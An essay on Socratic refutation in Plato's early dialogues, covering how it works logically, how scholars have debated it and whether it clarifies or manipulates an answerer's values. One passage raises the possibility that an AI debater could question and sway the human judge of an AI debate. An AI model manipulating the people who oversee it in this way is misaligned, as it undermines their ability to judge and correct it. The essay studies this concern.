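# Socratic refutation as a way of clarifying a person's values

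## Socrates, Plato's dialogues and the practice of refutation

Socrates (469–399 BC) was an Athenian philosopher who spent much of his life questioning people about how to live. He asked generals what courage is and a religious expert what piety is, and from their answers he drew conclusions that contradicted what they had first said. Scholars call this practice the elenchus, after a Greek word for a test or refutation. Socrates took no money for it and denied that he was a teacher. In 399 a jury of his fellow citizens convicted him of corrupting the young and of not believing in the city's gods, and the city put him to death.

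Socrates wrote nothing. The main witnesses are the comic playwright Aristophanes, the soldier and historian Xenophon, and Plato, who was about twenty-five at the time of the trial. Their accounts differ greatly, and the question of which one, if any, portrays the historical man is known as the Socratic problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates* treats it as still unsolved. Philosophers often avoid the problem by using "Socrates" to mean the character in a group of Plato's dialogues, and the name has that meaning here.

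These works are usually called the early, or Socratic, dialogues. Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, lists fourteen, including only part of the *Meno* and only the first book of the *Republic*. Wolfsdorf (2019), in *Socrates, Vlastos, and Analytic Philosophy*, gives the same fourteen as the usual list. The label "early" is based on a conjecture about the order in which Plato wrote the dialogues, but Benson's account of the elenchus does not depend on that conjecture.

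| Dialogue | Who answers Socrates | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Apology* | Meletus, briefly | Socrates' defence at his trial |
| *Charmides* | Charmides, Critias | Self-control |
| *Crito* | Crito | Whether Socrates should escape from prison |
| *Euthydemus* | Cleinias and others | Philosophy against refutation for sport |
| *Euthyphro* | Euthyphro | Piety |
| *Gorgias* | Gorgias, Polus, Callicles | Rhetoric; whether doing wrong is worse than suffering it |
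| *Hippias Major* | Hippias | Beauty |
| *Hippias Minor* | Hippias | Whether Achilles or Odysseus was the better man |
| *Ion* | Ion, a reciter of Homer | What a reciter knows |
| *Laches* | Laches, Nicias | Courage |
| *Lysis* | Lysis, Menexenus | Friendship |
| *Meno* (first part) | Meno | Virtue |
| *Protagoras* | Protagoras | Whether virtue is one thing and whether anyone can teach it |
| *Republic* I | Cephalus, Polemarchus, Thrasymachus | Justice |

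### The oracle at Delphi

In the *Apology* (translated by Harold North Fowler in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 1*, 1914), Socrates tells the jury how he made so many enemies. His friend Chaerephon went to Delphi and asked Apollo's oracle whether anyone was wiser than Socrates. The priestess replied that no one was. This puzzled Socrates, because he knew of no wisdom in himself, great or small, but believed that a god cannot lie. So he went looking for a man plainly wiser than himself, whom he could present to the oracle as a counterexample.

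Socrates began with a politician, whom he declines to name. Many people thought the man wise, and the man himself thought so most of all, but after talking with him Socrates concluded that he was not. He tried to show the man this, which made an enemy of him and of many who were listening. Walking away, Socrates reasoned that neither of them knew anything fine and good, but that he at least did not think he did. He then talked with a man who had a still greater reputation for wisdom and came to the same conclusion.

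Socrates next went to the poets and asked them what they meant in the poems they seemed to have worked on hardest. Almost any bystander could have explained the poems better than the poets did. He decided that poets compose by a kind of inspiration, as prophets do, and that their success with verse had persuaded them that they were wise about everything else. The craftsmen did know many things that he did not. But each of them also thought he was very wise about the most important matters because he was good at his trade, and Socrates believed this folly overshadowed the skill.

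Socrates concluded that the god had used his name as an example, to show that human wisdom is worth little and that the wisest person is the one who sees this. From then on he treated his questioning as a service to the god, and it left him very poor.

When Socrates refuted someone on a subject, bystanders regularly assumed that he was wise about it himself, and he assures the jury that he was not. Showing that a man's answers conflict takes a different ability from knowing the right answer, but an audience does not easily tell the two apart. The people he examined resented him. The sons of the richest families followed him about, enjoyed watching him question people and began doing it themselves. He complains that their victims were angry with him when they should have been angry with themselves. He traces the prosecution to this resentment, saying that Meletus was aggrieved on behalf of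 the poets, Anytus on behalf of the craftsmen and politicians, and Lycon on behalf of the orators.

All this comes from the *Apology*, Plato's version of the speech Socrates gave in his own defence. According to Brown's *Socratic Methods*, Wolfsdorf has argued that Plato's purposes in the *Apology* distort its picture of what Socrates did. The speech and the dialogues agree on at least one point. Benson counted 34 people with whom Socrates converses in the Socratic dialogues, 21 of whom have some claim to wisdom that he goes on to examine, and none of these claims survives.

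### Elenchus, aporia and the "What is courage?" question

Elenchus is the practice of testing a person by deriving, from his own answers, the denial of something he has asserted. In every elenchus, a questioner chooses the line of questions. The answerer states a thesis, the claim that the refutation appears to target, and then accepts or rejects further statements that the questioner puts to him. The statements he accepts are the premises. If the questioner can derive the denial of the thesis from them, the answerer has contradicted himself.

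Often the thesis is a definition. In the *Laches*, Socrates asks the general Laches what courage is, and Laches replies that a courageous man stays at his post and does not run from the enemy. Socrates points out that some soldiers fight bravely while retreating, and that people show courage at sea, in illness and in poverty. Laches has described one kind of courageous man, but Socrates wants the single feature that all courageous people share. John Cooper explains in *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) that such a definition is attractive because it would serve as a model for judging whether any particular person or action has the quality. Such a model would be useful to someone deciding how to live.

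Socrates never gets a definition that satisfies him, and most of these conversations, though not all, as Wolfsdorf notes, end in aporia. The word means roughly "having no way through" and describes the perplexity of someone who can no longer say what he thought he knew. A person can be in this state without admitting ignorance. After his second attempt fails, Laches is annoyed because he believes he knows what courage is but cannot put it into words. Benson puts Euthyphro and the boy Menexenus in the same position, and reckons that only seven of the 21 people questioned ever accept that they do not know.

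The Greek noun *elenchos* had a long history before Plato. James Lesher traced it from Homer, where it has to do with shame, through such senses as "contest", "test" and "cross-examination" to "proof" and "refutation". His essay appeared in *Does Socrates Have a Method?*, edited by Scott (2002), where Harold Tarrant also counted the occurrences of the word and its relatives in Plato. Tarrant found few outside the *Gorgias*, *Euthydemus* and *Hippias Major*, and thought that they suit hostile encounters between rivals. He preferred another of Plato's words, *exetasis*, "examination", for the friendlier conversations. Charles Young, replying in the same volume, doubted that the two words divide so neatly. Plato never settled on a technical term, and the Greek word behind the modern scholarly term "elenchus" could mean shaming a person as well as refuting him.

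### From Grote to Vlastos, and whether there is one method at all

According to Brown, two Victorian scholars, George Grote in 1865 and Lewis Campbell in 1867, started the habit of calling Socrates' method "the elenchus". Grote, a historian of Greece, wrote in the preface to *Plato and the Other Companions of Sokrates* that he had deliberately emphasized the "negative vein" of the dialogues. A reviewer in The Spectator in July 1865 conceded that the view of Socrates' teaching as almost entirely negative could not be altogether wrong, but argued against Grote that some negative teaching has a strongly positive drift, a point scholars still debate.

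Richard Robinson's 1941 book on Plato's earlier dialogues set out the logical form of a refutation, in which Socrates picks out a claim, elicits further premises, and shows that these entail the claim's negation. Few people followed it up. Wolfsdorf can think of no other book from the first sixty-five years of the twentieth century that treats the early dialogues in the manner of analytic philosophy, with its close attention to argument.

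Socratic refutation became a major topic after Gregory Vlastos published "The Socratic Elenchus" in 1983. Vlastos, then the most influential scholar of Greek philosophy in the United States, held that Socrates claims to prove moral theses false by refutation, and asked what could justify that claim. In *Socratic Philosophizing*, Wolfsdorf (2013) surveyed the next quarter-century of work on Socrates' method and found that most of it concerned this question.

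Some of Vlastos's critics denied that Socratic refutation was a single method. Michelle Carpenter and Ronald Polansky argued in Scott's volume, *Does Socrates Have a Method?*, that the refutations vary in form, target and purpose, and that some begin before the answerer has offered an opinion. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith went further and wrote that there is no such thing as "the Socratic elenchos". O'Connor, in a review of the volume, summed up its answer to the title question as "No".

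Brickhouse and Smith also had an earlier argument, based on expertise. Socrates expects experts to work in an orderly way towards an orderly result, and to be able to explain and teach what they do. His own questioning typically leaves people perplexed, which is hardly an orderly result, and he claims no knowledge of virtue. Brown replies that someone could be expert at examining people without being expert in the subject on which he examines them, and that nothing in Plato restricts methods to experts. As for the variety, Socrates tells his jury that he has a "customary manner" of speaking, and a general manner can have many applications. Brown asks whether a sculptor who works in both wood and stone has two methods or one method and two materials, which seems to depend on how one counts methods.

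Scholars disagree about which exchanges count as an elenchus. During his trial, Socrates cross-examines his accuser Meletus about who corrupts the young and confuses him. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as its example of an elenchus, but Benson says it is not one. He identifies the elenchus by its purpose, which is to examine someone's reputed wisdom, either to learn from him or to persuade him that he lacks it. Socrates has no doubt that Meletus lacks wisdom, and he wants to persuade the jurors rather than Meletus.

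Whether Socratic refutation should be called a method matters little to a study of what it does to people's values. Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that Socrates repeatedly uses a person's answers to contradict something the same person has said. The variety among the refutations does matter, because one staged in front of a jury may affect the answerer quite differently from one conducted with an old friend in a prison cell. Evidence about one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

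### Learning something or being moved

Vlastos thought that the elenchus aimed both to discover how every human being ought to live and to find out whether the person answering lives that way. It therefore tests the answerer's values as well as his opinions. Socrates is not neutral, either. In the *Apology* he describes asking Athenians whether they are not ashamed to pursue money, reputation and honour while neglecting truth and the state of their souls, and Brown calls this a project of conversion. King (1987), in *Elenchus, Self-Blame and the Socratic Paradox*, likewise holds that an elenchus can fundamentally reorient someone's values, a change that might even be compared to a moral conversion.

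A change like that could come about through value clarification, which is coming to see more accurately what one already values and how those values bear on one another. It could also come about through manipulation: changing what a person judges or values by means that do not work through reasons the person could inspect and accept. (There are other possibilities. Someone may adopt a wholly new value for good reasons, and that is neither.)

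Suppose a father says that nothing matters more to him than his children's happiness, and a few questions later says he would disown a son who left the family business. When the questioner puts the two statements side by side, the father withdraws the second, and a transcript might not show why. He may never have compared the statements before, and can now tell which he cares about more. He may have been embarrassed because his friends were listening. Or the questioner may have chosen the word "disown" because it would sound ugly when repeated, and with milder wording and a different order of questions the father would have given up the first statement instead.

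When a skilled questioner shows someone that his values conflict, that person may have learned something about his values, or the questioner may only have swayed him. This distinction matters now because AI systems may come to question the people who judge them. In AI debate, a proposed method of supervision, two systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. If a debater could question the judge, it could start with what the judge values.

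## The steps of a refutation and what they logically show

A father who puts his children's happiness first, yet would disown a son for leaving the family business, can feel the difficulty as soon as he hears those two statements together. In Plato the conflict usually takes at least three statements, and it stays hidden until someone combines them. Vlastos called the usual pattern the standard elenchus. In the account that *Socratic Philosophizing* gives of it, the steps are roughly these:

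1. The answerer asserts a thesis, *p*, which Socrates thinks is false.
2. Socrates asks him to agree to further premises, *q* and *r*, and he does.
3. Socrates argues, and the answerer agrees, that *q* and *r* together entail not-*p*.
4. Socrates concludes that *p* is false, and the answerer drops it.

Socrates offers no argument for the premises he uses, so their only support is the answerer's agreement. Benson describes the first three steps similarly but ends with a weaker conclusion, that *p*, *q* and *r* are not all true. He also lists how people respond at this point. Euthyphro revises his answer, Hippias offers a new one, Charmides admits that he does not know, and Polus takes over from Gorgias. At the very end, Euthyphro walks off annoyed. Vlastos observed that nobody takes back a premise to save the thesis, although the answerer could have done so in each of the following refutations.

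### Temperance and quietness

In the *Charmides* (available in English on Perseus), Socrates asks Charmides, a handsome boy from a great Athenian family, whether he is temperate, as his guardian Critias has said. "Temperance" translates *sôphrosynê*, which literally means soundness of mind and covered both self-control and the good manners Athenians expected of a well-bred youth. Charmides blushes. If he says no, he is calling Critias and many others liars, and if he says yes, he is boasting. Socrates suggests that they find out by asking what temperance is, since anyone who has it should have some opinion about it.

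After some hesitation, Charmides answers that temperance is quietness, by which he means doing everything, such as walking in the street or talking, in an orderly and quiet way. Socrates asks whether temperance is honourable, and Charmides says that it is. (The Greek word, *kalon*, also means "beautiful", "fine" and "admirable".) Socrates then asks whether it is more honourable to write the same letters quickly or quietly, and Charmides says quickly. He gives the same answer about reading, playing the lyre, wrestling and boxing. He also agrees that in running and jumping, quick movements are honourable and quiet ones disgraceful. Socrates turns to the mind and gets similar answers about learning, teaching, remembering and deliberating. He concludes that temperance, being honourable, cannot be quietness.

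Stripped down, Charmides has agreed to three statements:

- *p*: Temperance is quietness.
- *q*: Temperance is always honourable.
- *r*: Quietness is not always honourable.

If temperance and quietness were the same thing, anything true of one would be true of the other, so the three claims cannot all be true.

Some scholars think that Socrates' own version of the argument is invalid. Gerasimos Santas objected that most of the examples show only that quiet actions are less admirable than quick ones, so quiet actions could still be somewhat admirable, and therefore temperate. Tsouna defends the argument in *Charmides' First Definition of Sôphrosynê* by supplying the unstated premises that temperance is among the most admirable things there are and that an admirable way of acting is never less admirable than its opposite. The running and jumping example does not need these premises, because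 Charmides calls its quiet movements disgraceful.

Halfway through, Socrates makes what looks like a plain mistake, though the final conclusion does not depend on it. He argues that because temperance is honourable, quickness is more temperate than quietness in bodily matters. By that reasoning, anything honourable would be temperate. Charmides agrees at once, and Tsouna remarks that he might have avoided the trap if he had been slower to respond. His hasty answer is thus slight evidence against what he later concedes about quick minds.

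Charmides could have rejected *r*. The Greek word for "quietly" ranges in meaning from "calmly" and "unobtrusively" to "slowly" and "sluggishly", and Socrates uses all of these senses. Charmides was thinking of composure, and a boxer can be both composed and fast. He could have replied that the quietness he meant is never disgraceful. He would then have had to explain which kind of quietness that is, and to believe that it is always admirable, even in a man who stays calm and unobtrusive while his neighbour's house burns. That would have been moderately difficult, but denying *q* would have been much harder. People praise Charmides for his temperance, and he would have been telling a room full of admirers that temperance is sometimes not admirable.

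Even if the refutation does not settle what temperance is, Charmides may have learned something about his own values. He admires both quiet behaviour and quick performance, and had perhaps never noticed that the two can conflict until Socrates questioned him.

### Courage and endurance

In the *Laches*, also on Perseus, Laches first tries to define courage as staying at one's post. Socrates helps him by defining something easier, quickness, as the power of getting a lot done in a short time, whether in running, speaking or playing the harp. Laches then sees what kind of definition Socrates wants and proposes that courage is a certain endurance of the soul.

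Socrates says he is almost certain that Laches counts courage among the noble qualities, and Laches replies that it is among the noblest. Laches agrees that endurance combined with wisdom is noble and good, that endurance combined with folly is harmful, and that a harmful thing is not noble. So some endurance is not courage. Socrates then states the obvious revision, that courage must be wise endurance, and Laches accepts it without much enthusiasm.

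But wise about what? Socrates runs through cases:

- A man keeps spending money because he knows that he will make more. Laches does not call him courageous.
- A doctor's son has inflammation of the lungs and begs for food or drink, and the doctor steadily refuses. This is not courage either.
- A soldier holds his ground because he has worked out that help is coming, that the enemy is weaker and that he has the better position. Laches thinks that a man who stands firm on the other side is more courageous.
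- A cavalryman who holds out without knowing how to ride well is more courageous than a skilled one. The same goes for slingers and archers.
- People who go down into a well and dive without any skill at it are more courageous than experts.

Laches also agrees that these unskilled people are more foolish in the risks they take. Socrates reminds him that foolish endurance was base and harmful and that courage was noble, and yet they are now calling foolish endurance courage. He asks whether Laches thinks they can be right. Laches does not. (He had said only "more courageous" and "more foolish", and Socrates drops the "more".) His commitments are now these:

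- *p*: Courage is wise endurance.
- *q*: Courage is always noble.
- *r*: Foolish endurance is never noble.
- *s*: The unskilled diver's endurance is foolish, and it is courage.

Here *p* conflicts directly with *s*, and *q*, *r* and *s* conflict with one another even without *p*. Laches would therefore still contradict himself if he gave up only his definition. To remove every conflict by withdrawing a single statement, he would have to withdraw *s*, the one about the diver. Socrates also leaves the definition open, proposing that they show endurance in their search in case endurance turns out to be courage after all.

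A little later in the Perseus text, the other general, Nicias, refuses to grant what Laches granted about the diver. He holds that courage is knowledge of what to fear and what to dare. Laches asks about the animals that everyone calls brave. Nicias replies that they are fearless and foolish, like small children, and that fearlessness and courage are different things. Laches protests that Nicias is denying courage to people who everyone admits have it. To agree with Nicias, Laches would have had to deny that a soldier who stands firm against the odds is courageous, and a general can hardly believe that without changing his mind about many of the men he admires.

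Laches could have given a reply that conceded less. The diver lacks skill, but someone who climbs into a well to save a drowning child may judge correctly that the risk is worth taking. His endurance is then unskilled but not foolish. Laches would have had to say what sort of wisdom courage requires if it is not skill, which Nicias goes on to attempt. Nicias says that a doctor knows what is healthy and what is diseased, but that this knowledge does not tell him whether a particular patient would be better off dead.

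### Piety and the quarrels of the gods

Euthyphro meets Socrates outside a magistrate's court, where Euthyphro has come to prosecute his father for murder. One of Euthyphro's hired workmen got drunk and killed a household slave. The father tied the workman up, threw him into a ditch and sent to Athens to ask the religious authorities what to do. The workman died of hunger and cold before the answer came. Euthyphro's relatives think it impious for a son to prosecute his father. Euthyphro claims to have exact knowledge of piety, so Socrates asks him what it is.

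In Plato's *Euthyphro* (translated by Fowler, 1914), Euthyphro's second answer is that what is dear to the gods is pious and what is not dear to them is impious. Socrates restates the second half as what is hateful to the gods, and gets Euthyphro to agree that the pious and the impious are exact opposites. Euthyphro has also said that the gods quarrel. Socrates points out that people settle disagreements about number by arithmetic and disagreements about size or weight by measuring or weighing, but become enemies over right and wrong, noble and disgraceful, good and bad. Euthyphro agrees that if the gods quarrel, it must be over these. Each god loves what he thinks right and hates the opposite, so some gods hate what others love, and by this definition the same things are both pious and impious.

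- *p*: Whatever is dear to gods is pious, and whatever is hateful to gods is impious.
- *q*: Some things are dear to some gods and hateful to others.
- *r*: Nothing is both pious and impious.

Euthyphro could have escaped the refutation by denying that the gods quarrel. Socrates has just said that he finds stories of such quarrels hard to accept, and Wolfsdorf (2003), in *Socrates' Pursuit of Definitions*, thinks it obvious that Socrates does not believe this premise himself. But Euthyphro uses these stories to prove that he is right to prosecute his father. Zeus, he argues, is the best and most just of the gods, and Zeus chained his own father for devouring his children. If Euthyphro denied that the gods quarrel, he would lose the precedent he needs to answer his angry family, along with much of the special knowledge he has been boasting about.

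Euthyphro replies that surely no god denies that a man who kills unjustly must be punished. Socrates answers that no human being denies this either. Defendants argue about whether they acted unjustly, and the gods could be arguing about the same thing in the case of Euthyphro's father. Socrates then suggests an amendment, that the pious is what all the gods love and the impious what they all hate. Euthyphro adopts it, changing his definition while keeping his belief that the gods quarrel.

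### What the contradiction leaves open

Charmides' three statements can't all be true, but any two of them can, and the same holds for Euthyphro's. Withdrawing any one statement therefore restores consistency, so the contradiction alone doesn't show that the thesis is the one to withdraw. If *q* and *r* entail not-*p*, then *p* and *q* also entail not-*r*, and *p* and *r* entail not-*q*.

Suppose Socrates had begun by asking Charmides whether quiet behaviour is ever dishonourable, and Charmides had said that it sometimes is. Suppose Charmides had then agreed that temperance is quietness and that temperance is always honourable. It would follow that quiet behaviour is never dishonourable, which contradicts his first answer. Charmides would have refuted himself with the same three statements, but he might have given up that first answer and come to think better of quietness.

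Robinson's 1941 book divided refutations into direct and indirect. In a direct refutation, Socrates derives the denial of the thesis from other premises alone, as he does with Charmides. In an indirect refutation, he uses the thesis as a premise and derives something the answerer cannot accept. The argument with Euthyphro is indirect, since Socrates assumes that the pious is what the gods love and concludes that some acts are both pious and impious. Anyone can rewrite an argument of one kind as the other, so the distinction doesn't affect which statement is false. It may affect the answerer, though, because he will probably blame his thesis if he sees an absurd result follow from it.

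Anyone who argues that a thesis is false faces the same difficulty as Socrates. As Benson says, they have to find premises that entail its denial. The argument succeeds if those premises are more credible than the thesis. Vlastos tried to explain how Socrates could move from showing that a person's beliefs conflict to showing that the thesis is false. He credited Socrates with the belief that anyone who holds a false moral belief also holds true ones that entail its denial. If an answerer took back a premise, Socrates could then use the answerer's other beliefs to refute him.

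### How much confidence has to go

People hold most of their beliefs with some degree of confidence, and the same reasoning applies to these degrees. If three claims cannot all be true, at most two of them are true. The probabilities that a person gives to the three claims add up to the number of them he should expect to be true. That number is an average over the possibilities, none of which contains more than two true claims, so it cannot be more than 2. For *n* claims that cannot all be true, the limit is *n* − 1.

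Suppose Charmides gives 0.9 to the claim that temperance is always honourable, 0.8 to the claim that quietness is not, and 0.7 to his definition. The total is 2.4, so he has to give up at least 0.4 somewhere. Here are three ways of doing it:

| | Temperance is always honourable | Quietness is not always honourable | Temperance is quietness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refutation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
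| He doubts the definition | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| He doubts what he said about quietness | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| He doubts all three a little | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

All three revisions are coherent, and none is logically better than the others. Charmides could doubt only his definition and conclude that it is probably false, or doubt only what he said about quietness and go on thinking the definition probably true. A sensible person might start with the claim he was least sure of, but Socrates never asks how sure anyone is. Charmides says "to be sure" when he grants that temperance is honourable and "apparently" when he grants that quiet running is disgraceful. That may reflect a difference in confidence, though "apparently" is also a routine way of agreeing in these dialogues.

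The number of premises matters too. Socrates needs four premises to refute Euthyphro: that the gods quarrel, that they quarrel about right and wrong, that each loves what he thinks right, and that nothing is both pious and impious. These premises and Euthyphro's thesis cannot all be true, so the probabilities he gives the five claims can total at most 4. If he gives each premise 0.9, he can give the thesis at most 0.4. With ten necessary premises at 0.9 each, the maximum for the thesis would be 1, so the premises would not limit it. A long chain of individually plausible steps may therefore give a person very little reason to change his mind. The many examples in the *Charmides* do not weaken the argument in this way, because one disgraceful case of quietness is enough.

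These figures assume that the three claims conflict. If Charmides thinks there is a one in ten chance that Socrates has made a mistake and all three are true, his total can be as high as 2.1.

### What Socrates expects of a definition

Wolfsdorf counted 27 definitions in the seven dialogues that search for one. Twenty-six of them fail because they violate a condition that Socrates himself accepts. In 22 of these cases, Socrates gets the answerer to agree to the condition and then to admit that the definition does not meet it. In the other four, he simply tells the answerer, or himself, that the definition is inadequate. So in a typical refutation, the premise *q* is a condition on definitions, and *r* is the premise that the definition does not meet it. Wolfsdorf thinks that Socrates believes every premise in 14 of the 22 arguments, and that he is unsure of some premise or disbelieves it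 in the other eight.

Some of the conditions apply to a definition of anything. Socrates wants what is the same in every case, so a definition must cover all the instances and nothing else. Defining courage as staying at one's post left out some kinds of courage, and defining it as endurance let in stubborn foolishness. The defining feature must also never be the opposite of what it defines. In the first book of the *Republic*, justice is defined as telling the truth and returning what one has borrowed. Socrates objects that it would be unjust to return weapons to a man who lent them while sane and wants them back after going mad.

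A definition must also explain what makes something the kind of thing it is. Socrates asks Euthyphro for the feature that makes all pious acts pious, and the amended answer, that the pious is what all the gods love, does not supply it. Socrates asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro does not follow, so Socrates gives him a simpler case. Something is a carried thing because somebody carries it, not the other way round. In the same way, a thing is dear to the gods because they love it. But Euthyphro has also agreed that the gods love pious things because those things are pious, so the gods' love cannot be what makes them pious.

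In the Perseus text, Socrates complains that Euthyphro has told him something that happens to piety, that all the gods love it, but not what it is. This definition fails even if the gods love all pious things and nothing else. Euthyphro could have replied that the gods need no reason for their love and that their love makes acts pious. He would then have had to accept that murder would be pious if the gods loved it.

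Welch (2007), in *Socratic definition in Plato's dialogues*, reduces these demands to four. A definition must pick out all and only the instances, name the very same property, and explain why the instances are instances. Evaluations of what it names must also not change with the context. Quietness seems to fail this last demand, since it is admirable in the street and disgraceful on the running track.

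Laches could have rejected Socrates' demand for a definition by saying that the things people call courageous have no single feature in common. He could still have valued courage as much as before, though he would have had no model for judging new cases, like the one Socrates asks Euthyphro to give for piety.

Other conditions apply only to the virtues. Temperance is always good and beneficial, courage is always noble, and justice never does harm. These are value judgements, and the refutations rely heavily on them. Charmides and Laches grant them immediately, and nobody in either conversation later questions whether they are true. The answerer changes his description of the virtue but keeps his high opinion of it. Refutations of this kind can therefore correct a man's idea of what courage is, but they do little to test his belief that courage is worth having.

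One can also ask how anyone could know that these conditions hold. According to *Socrates, the 'What is F-ness?' Question, and the Priority of Definition* (2022), Socrates appears to think that a person who cannot say what a virtue is cannot know anything else about it, and this is hard to reconcile with his use of premises about virtues that nobody has yet defined. John Beversluis, a severe critic of Socrates' arguments, suggested that when Charmides was asked whether temperance is admirable, he should have replied that he could not know until they found out what it was. Tsouna answers that this reply does not suit a boy who has never talked with Socrates before. That explains why Charmides does not give it, but the objection would still be a good one from someone older. Socrates' best answer would be to admit that Charmides only believes that temperance is admirable and does not know it.

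## The rule that the answerer must say what he believes

Socrates requires the answerer to say only what he believes, a demand scholars call the sincerity rule. Charmides, for example, only believes that temperance is admirable, but Socrates asks for no more than a belief, as long as it is Charmides' own.

Socrates states this rule in several dialogues. In the *Crito*, he is in prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito wants him to escape. Socrates proposes that one should never do wrong, even in return for a wrong, but warns Crito not to agree unless he believes it, because few people hold this view or ever will. In Plato's *Protagoras* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb, 1924), the famous teacher Protagoras doubts that justice is holy and holiness just, but offers to assume it if Socrates likes. Socrates refuses, because he wants to test the two of them, not an "if you like". In the *Gorgias*,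 he complains to Callicles, an ambitious young Athenian, that they cannot look for the truth together if Callicles says things he does not think. In the first book of Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey, 1930), he asks Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, not to answer against his real belief, so that they can make progress.

Benson thinks that Socrates requires only that the answerer believe a premise. It need not be obvious or widely accepted, and Socrates need not believe it himself. In the *Laches*, he can use the claim that the unskilled diver is more courageous than the skilled one if and only if Laches believes it. This rule suits Socrates' practice of questioning anyone he meets, young or old, citizen or foreigner, since they all have beliefs.

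### Testing a sentence and testing a life

Robinson, quoted in Fiore's *Honesty, Shame, Courage* (2020), argued that a refutation cannot show that a man mistakenly thought he knew something unless he believed what he said. If Euthyphro had offered his definition of piety as an exercise, Socrates could still have shown that it conflicts with the stories of quarrelling gods, but Euthyphro would have lost nothing. Because he is prosecuting his father and claims to know that this is pious, the refutation affects what he is about to do. In eristic, by contrast, which is argument by question and answer that aims only at victory, a speaker can say whatever gives him an advantage.

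Nicias describes the effect in the *Laches*. He says that whoever talks with Socrates may begin on a quite different subject but ends up giving an account of how he lives now and has lived until now.

Brickhouse and Smith made this rule central to their interpretation in a 1991 paper. According to *Socratic Philosophizing*, they hold that Socrates examines people's lives by examining moral propositions. He learns from sincere answers how people think they should live. He also believes that people never act against their own view of what is best for them, a doctrine known as intellectualism. If that is right, a person's sincere opinions about how to live also guide his actions, and a contradiction among those opinions suggests that his pursuit of a good life is self-defeating.

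The doctrine is hard to believe, since plenty of people sincerely think they should drink less and then don't. Even Crito is a difficult case, because he and Socrates had often agreed that one must never do wrong, yet he arrives at the prison talking about money, reputation and the upbringing of Socrates' children. *Crito's Failure to Deliberate Socratically* argues that Plato is illustrating how fragile true beliefs are. Ordinary people may accept Socrates' principles if he argues with them for long enough, but then lose those beliefs when life becomes difficult.

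An intellectualist could reply that Crito, frightened for his friend, had temporarily stopped believing the principle, and so still acted on his beliefs. This reply preserves the doctrine that people act on their beliefs, but it weakens the test, because sincere answers would then show only what a person believes while he is answering. He might act on different beliefs the next day.

Socrates also has no way to check whether an answer is sincere. In Plato's *Gorgias* he tells Callicles that anyone testing a soul properly needs knowledge, goodwill and frankness. He says Gorgias and Polus were so bashful that they contradicted themselves in front of a large audience. Callicles would not agree with him out of bashfulness or a wish to deceive, he says, so any point they agree on will need no further test. Socrates is probably teasing, and Callicles later gives answers he does not mean. But the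 conditions are sensible, because agreement given out of politeness is weak evidence of a person's values.

### Protagoras answers for other people

Socrates does not always keep to the rule. Shortly after refusing the "if you like", he asks Protagoras whether a man who acts unjustly can be temperate in doing so. Protagoras says he would be ashamed to admit that, although many people say it. Socrates asks whether he should argue with those people or with Protagoras himself, and Protagoras suggests starting with the many. Socrates agrees, saying he does not mind whether the answers are Protagoras's own opinion, because he is mainly testing the argument, though he and Protagoras may be tested as well.

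Protagoras then answers with phrases such as "let us grant it" and becomes irritated. He avoids the questioning by giving a speech about how things that are good for one creature are bad for another, and how oil helps human hair but ruins plants. The audience applauds, and Socrates never finishes the argument about injustice.

Benson suggests that Protagoras may hold the popular view himself and be ashamed to say so. Protagoras was known for the doctrine that man is the measure of all things. If he thinks that whatever people believe is true, and knows that most people hold the popular view, he almost certainly sees that he is committed to it too. But nobody mentions the doctrine in the *Protagoras*, and on a common interpretation it makes the popular view true only for those who hold it, so Protagoras need not share it. A simpler explanation is that he was already answering against his will,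 and Socrates relaxed the rule to keep him talking.

### Thrasymachus and the remark that it makes no difference

Thrasymachus has claimed that injustice is more profitable than justice. He now adds that injustice belongs with virtue and wisdom, and that justice is a noble simplicity. Socrates finds this harder to attack. If Thrasymachus had called injustice profitable but shameful, as some people do, Socrates could have argued from conventional opinions. Socrates says he must go on anyway, as long as Thrasymachus is saying what he thinks, and that he believes Thrasymachus is. Thrasymachus asks what difference it makes to Socrates whether he believes it, and why Socrates doesn't just test the argument. Socrates replies that it makes no difference.

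Benson argues that this is not a denial of the sincerity rule, although it looks like an outright one, because the statement that injustice is virtue is the thesis under attack and not a premise. Socrates would like to use the premise that justice is virtue to show that the just life is more profitable. Thrasymachus will not grant that premise, so Socrates has to derive it from things Thrasymachus does grant.

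The derivation is strange. Thrasymachus agrees that a just man tries to outdo only unjust men, while an unjust man tries to outdo everybody. A musician tuning a lyre does not try to outdo another musician, nor does a doctor try to outdo another doctor, but ignorant people try to outdo experts and the ignorant alike. The just man therefore resembles the expert, who is wise and good. Thrasymachus has also agreed that a man has the qualities of those he resembles, so the just man is wise and good. The translator Shorey calls this a verbal fallacy. The likeness holds in only one respect, and the word for "outdo" covers both taking more than one's share and departing from what an expert would do. Thrasymachus makes these admissions reluctantly, sweating in the summer heat, and Socrates sees him blush for the first time.

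On Benson's reading, Thrasymachus now believes that justice is virtue, whatever else he believes. If he also believes that injustice is virtue, he has contradicted himself. If he was pretending, the later arguments can still show that his beliefs conflict. This accounts for the remark fairly well. But if Thrasymachus had privately thought justice a virtue all along, Socrates would not have needed the argument, as Benson notes, and sincerity would then have made some difference.

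The next exchange is harder to reconcile with the rule. Thrasymachus complains that Socrates won't let him make a speech, and offers to nod along as people do when old women tell stories. Socrates tells him not to answer against his own belief. Thrasymachus says he will do it to please him, and asks what more he wants. "Nothing, indeed," says Socrates, and carries on. He then gets Thrasymachus to grant several premises, including that the gods are just, though Thrasymachus says he is agreeing so as not to offend the company. The listeners may learn something from these arguments, but Socrates is no longer testing Thrasymachus.

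### What Socrates says Polus already believes

Socrates accepts answers from Protagoras and Thrasymachus that they may not believe. He even tells Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, that Polus believes the opposite of what he says.

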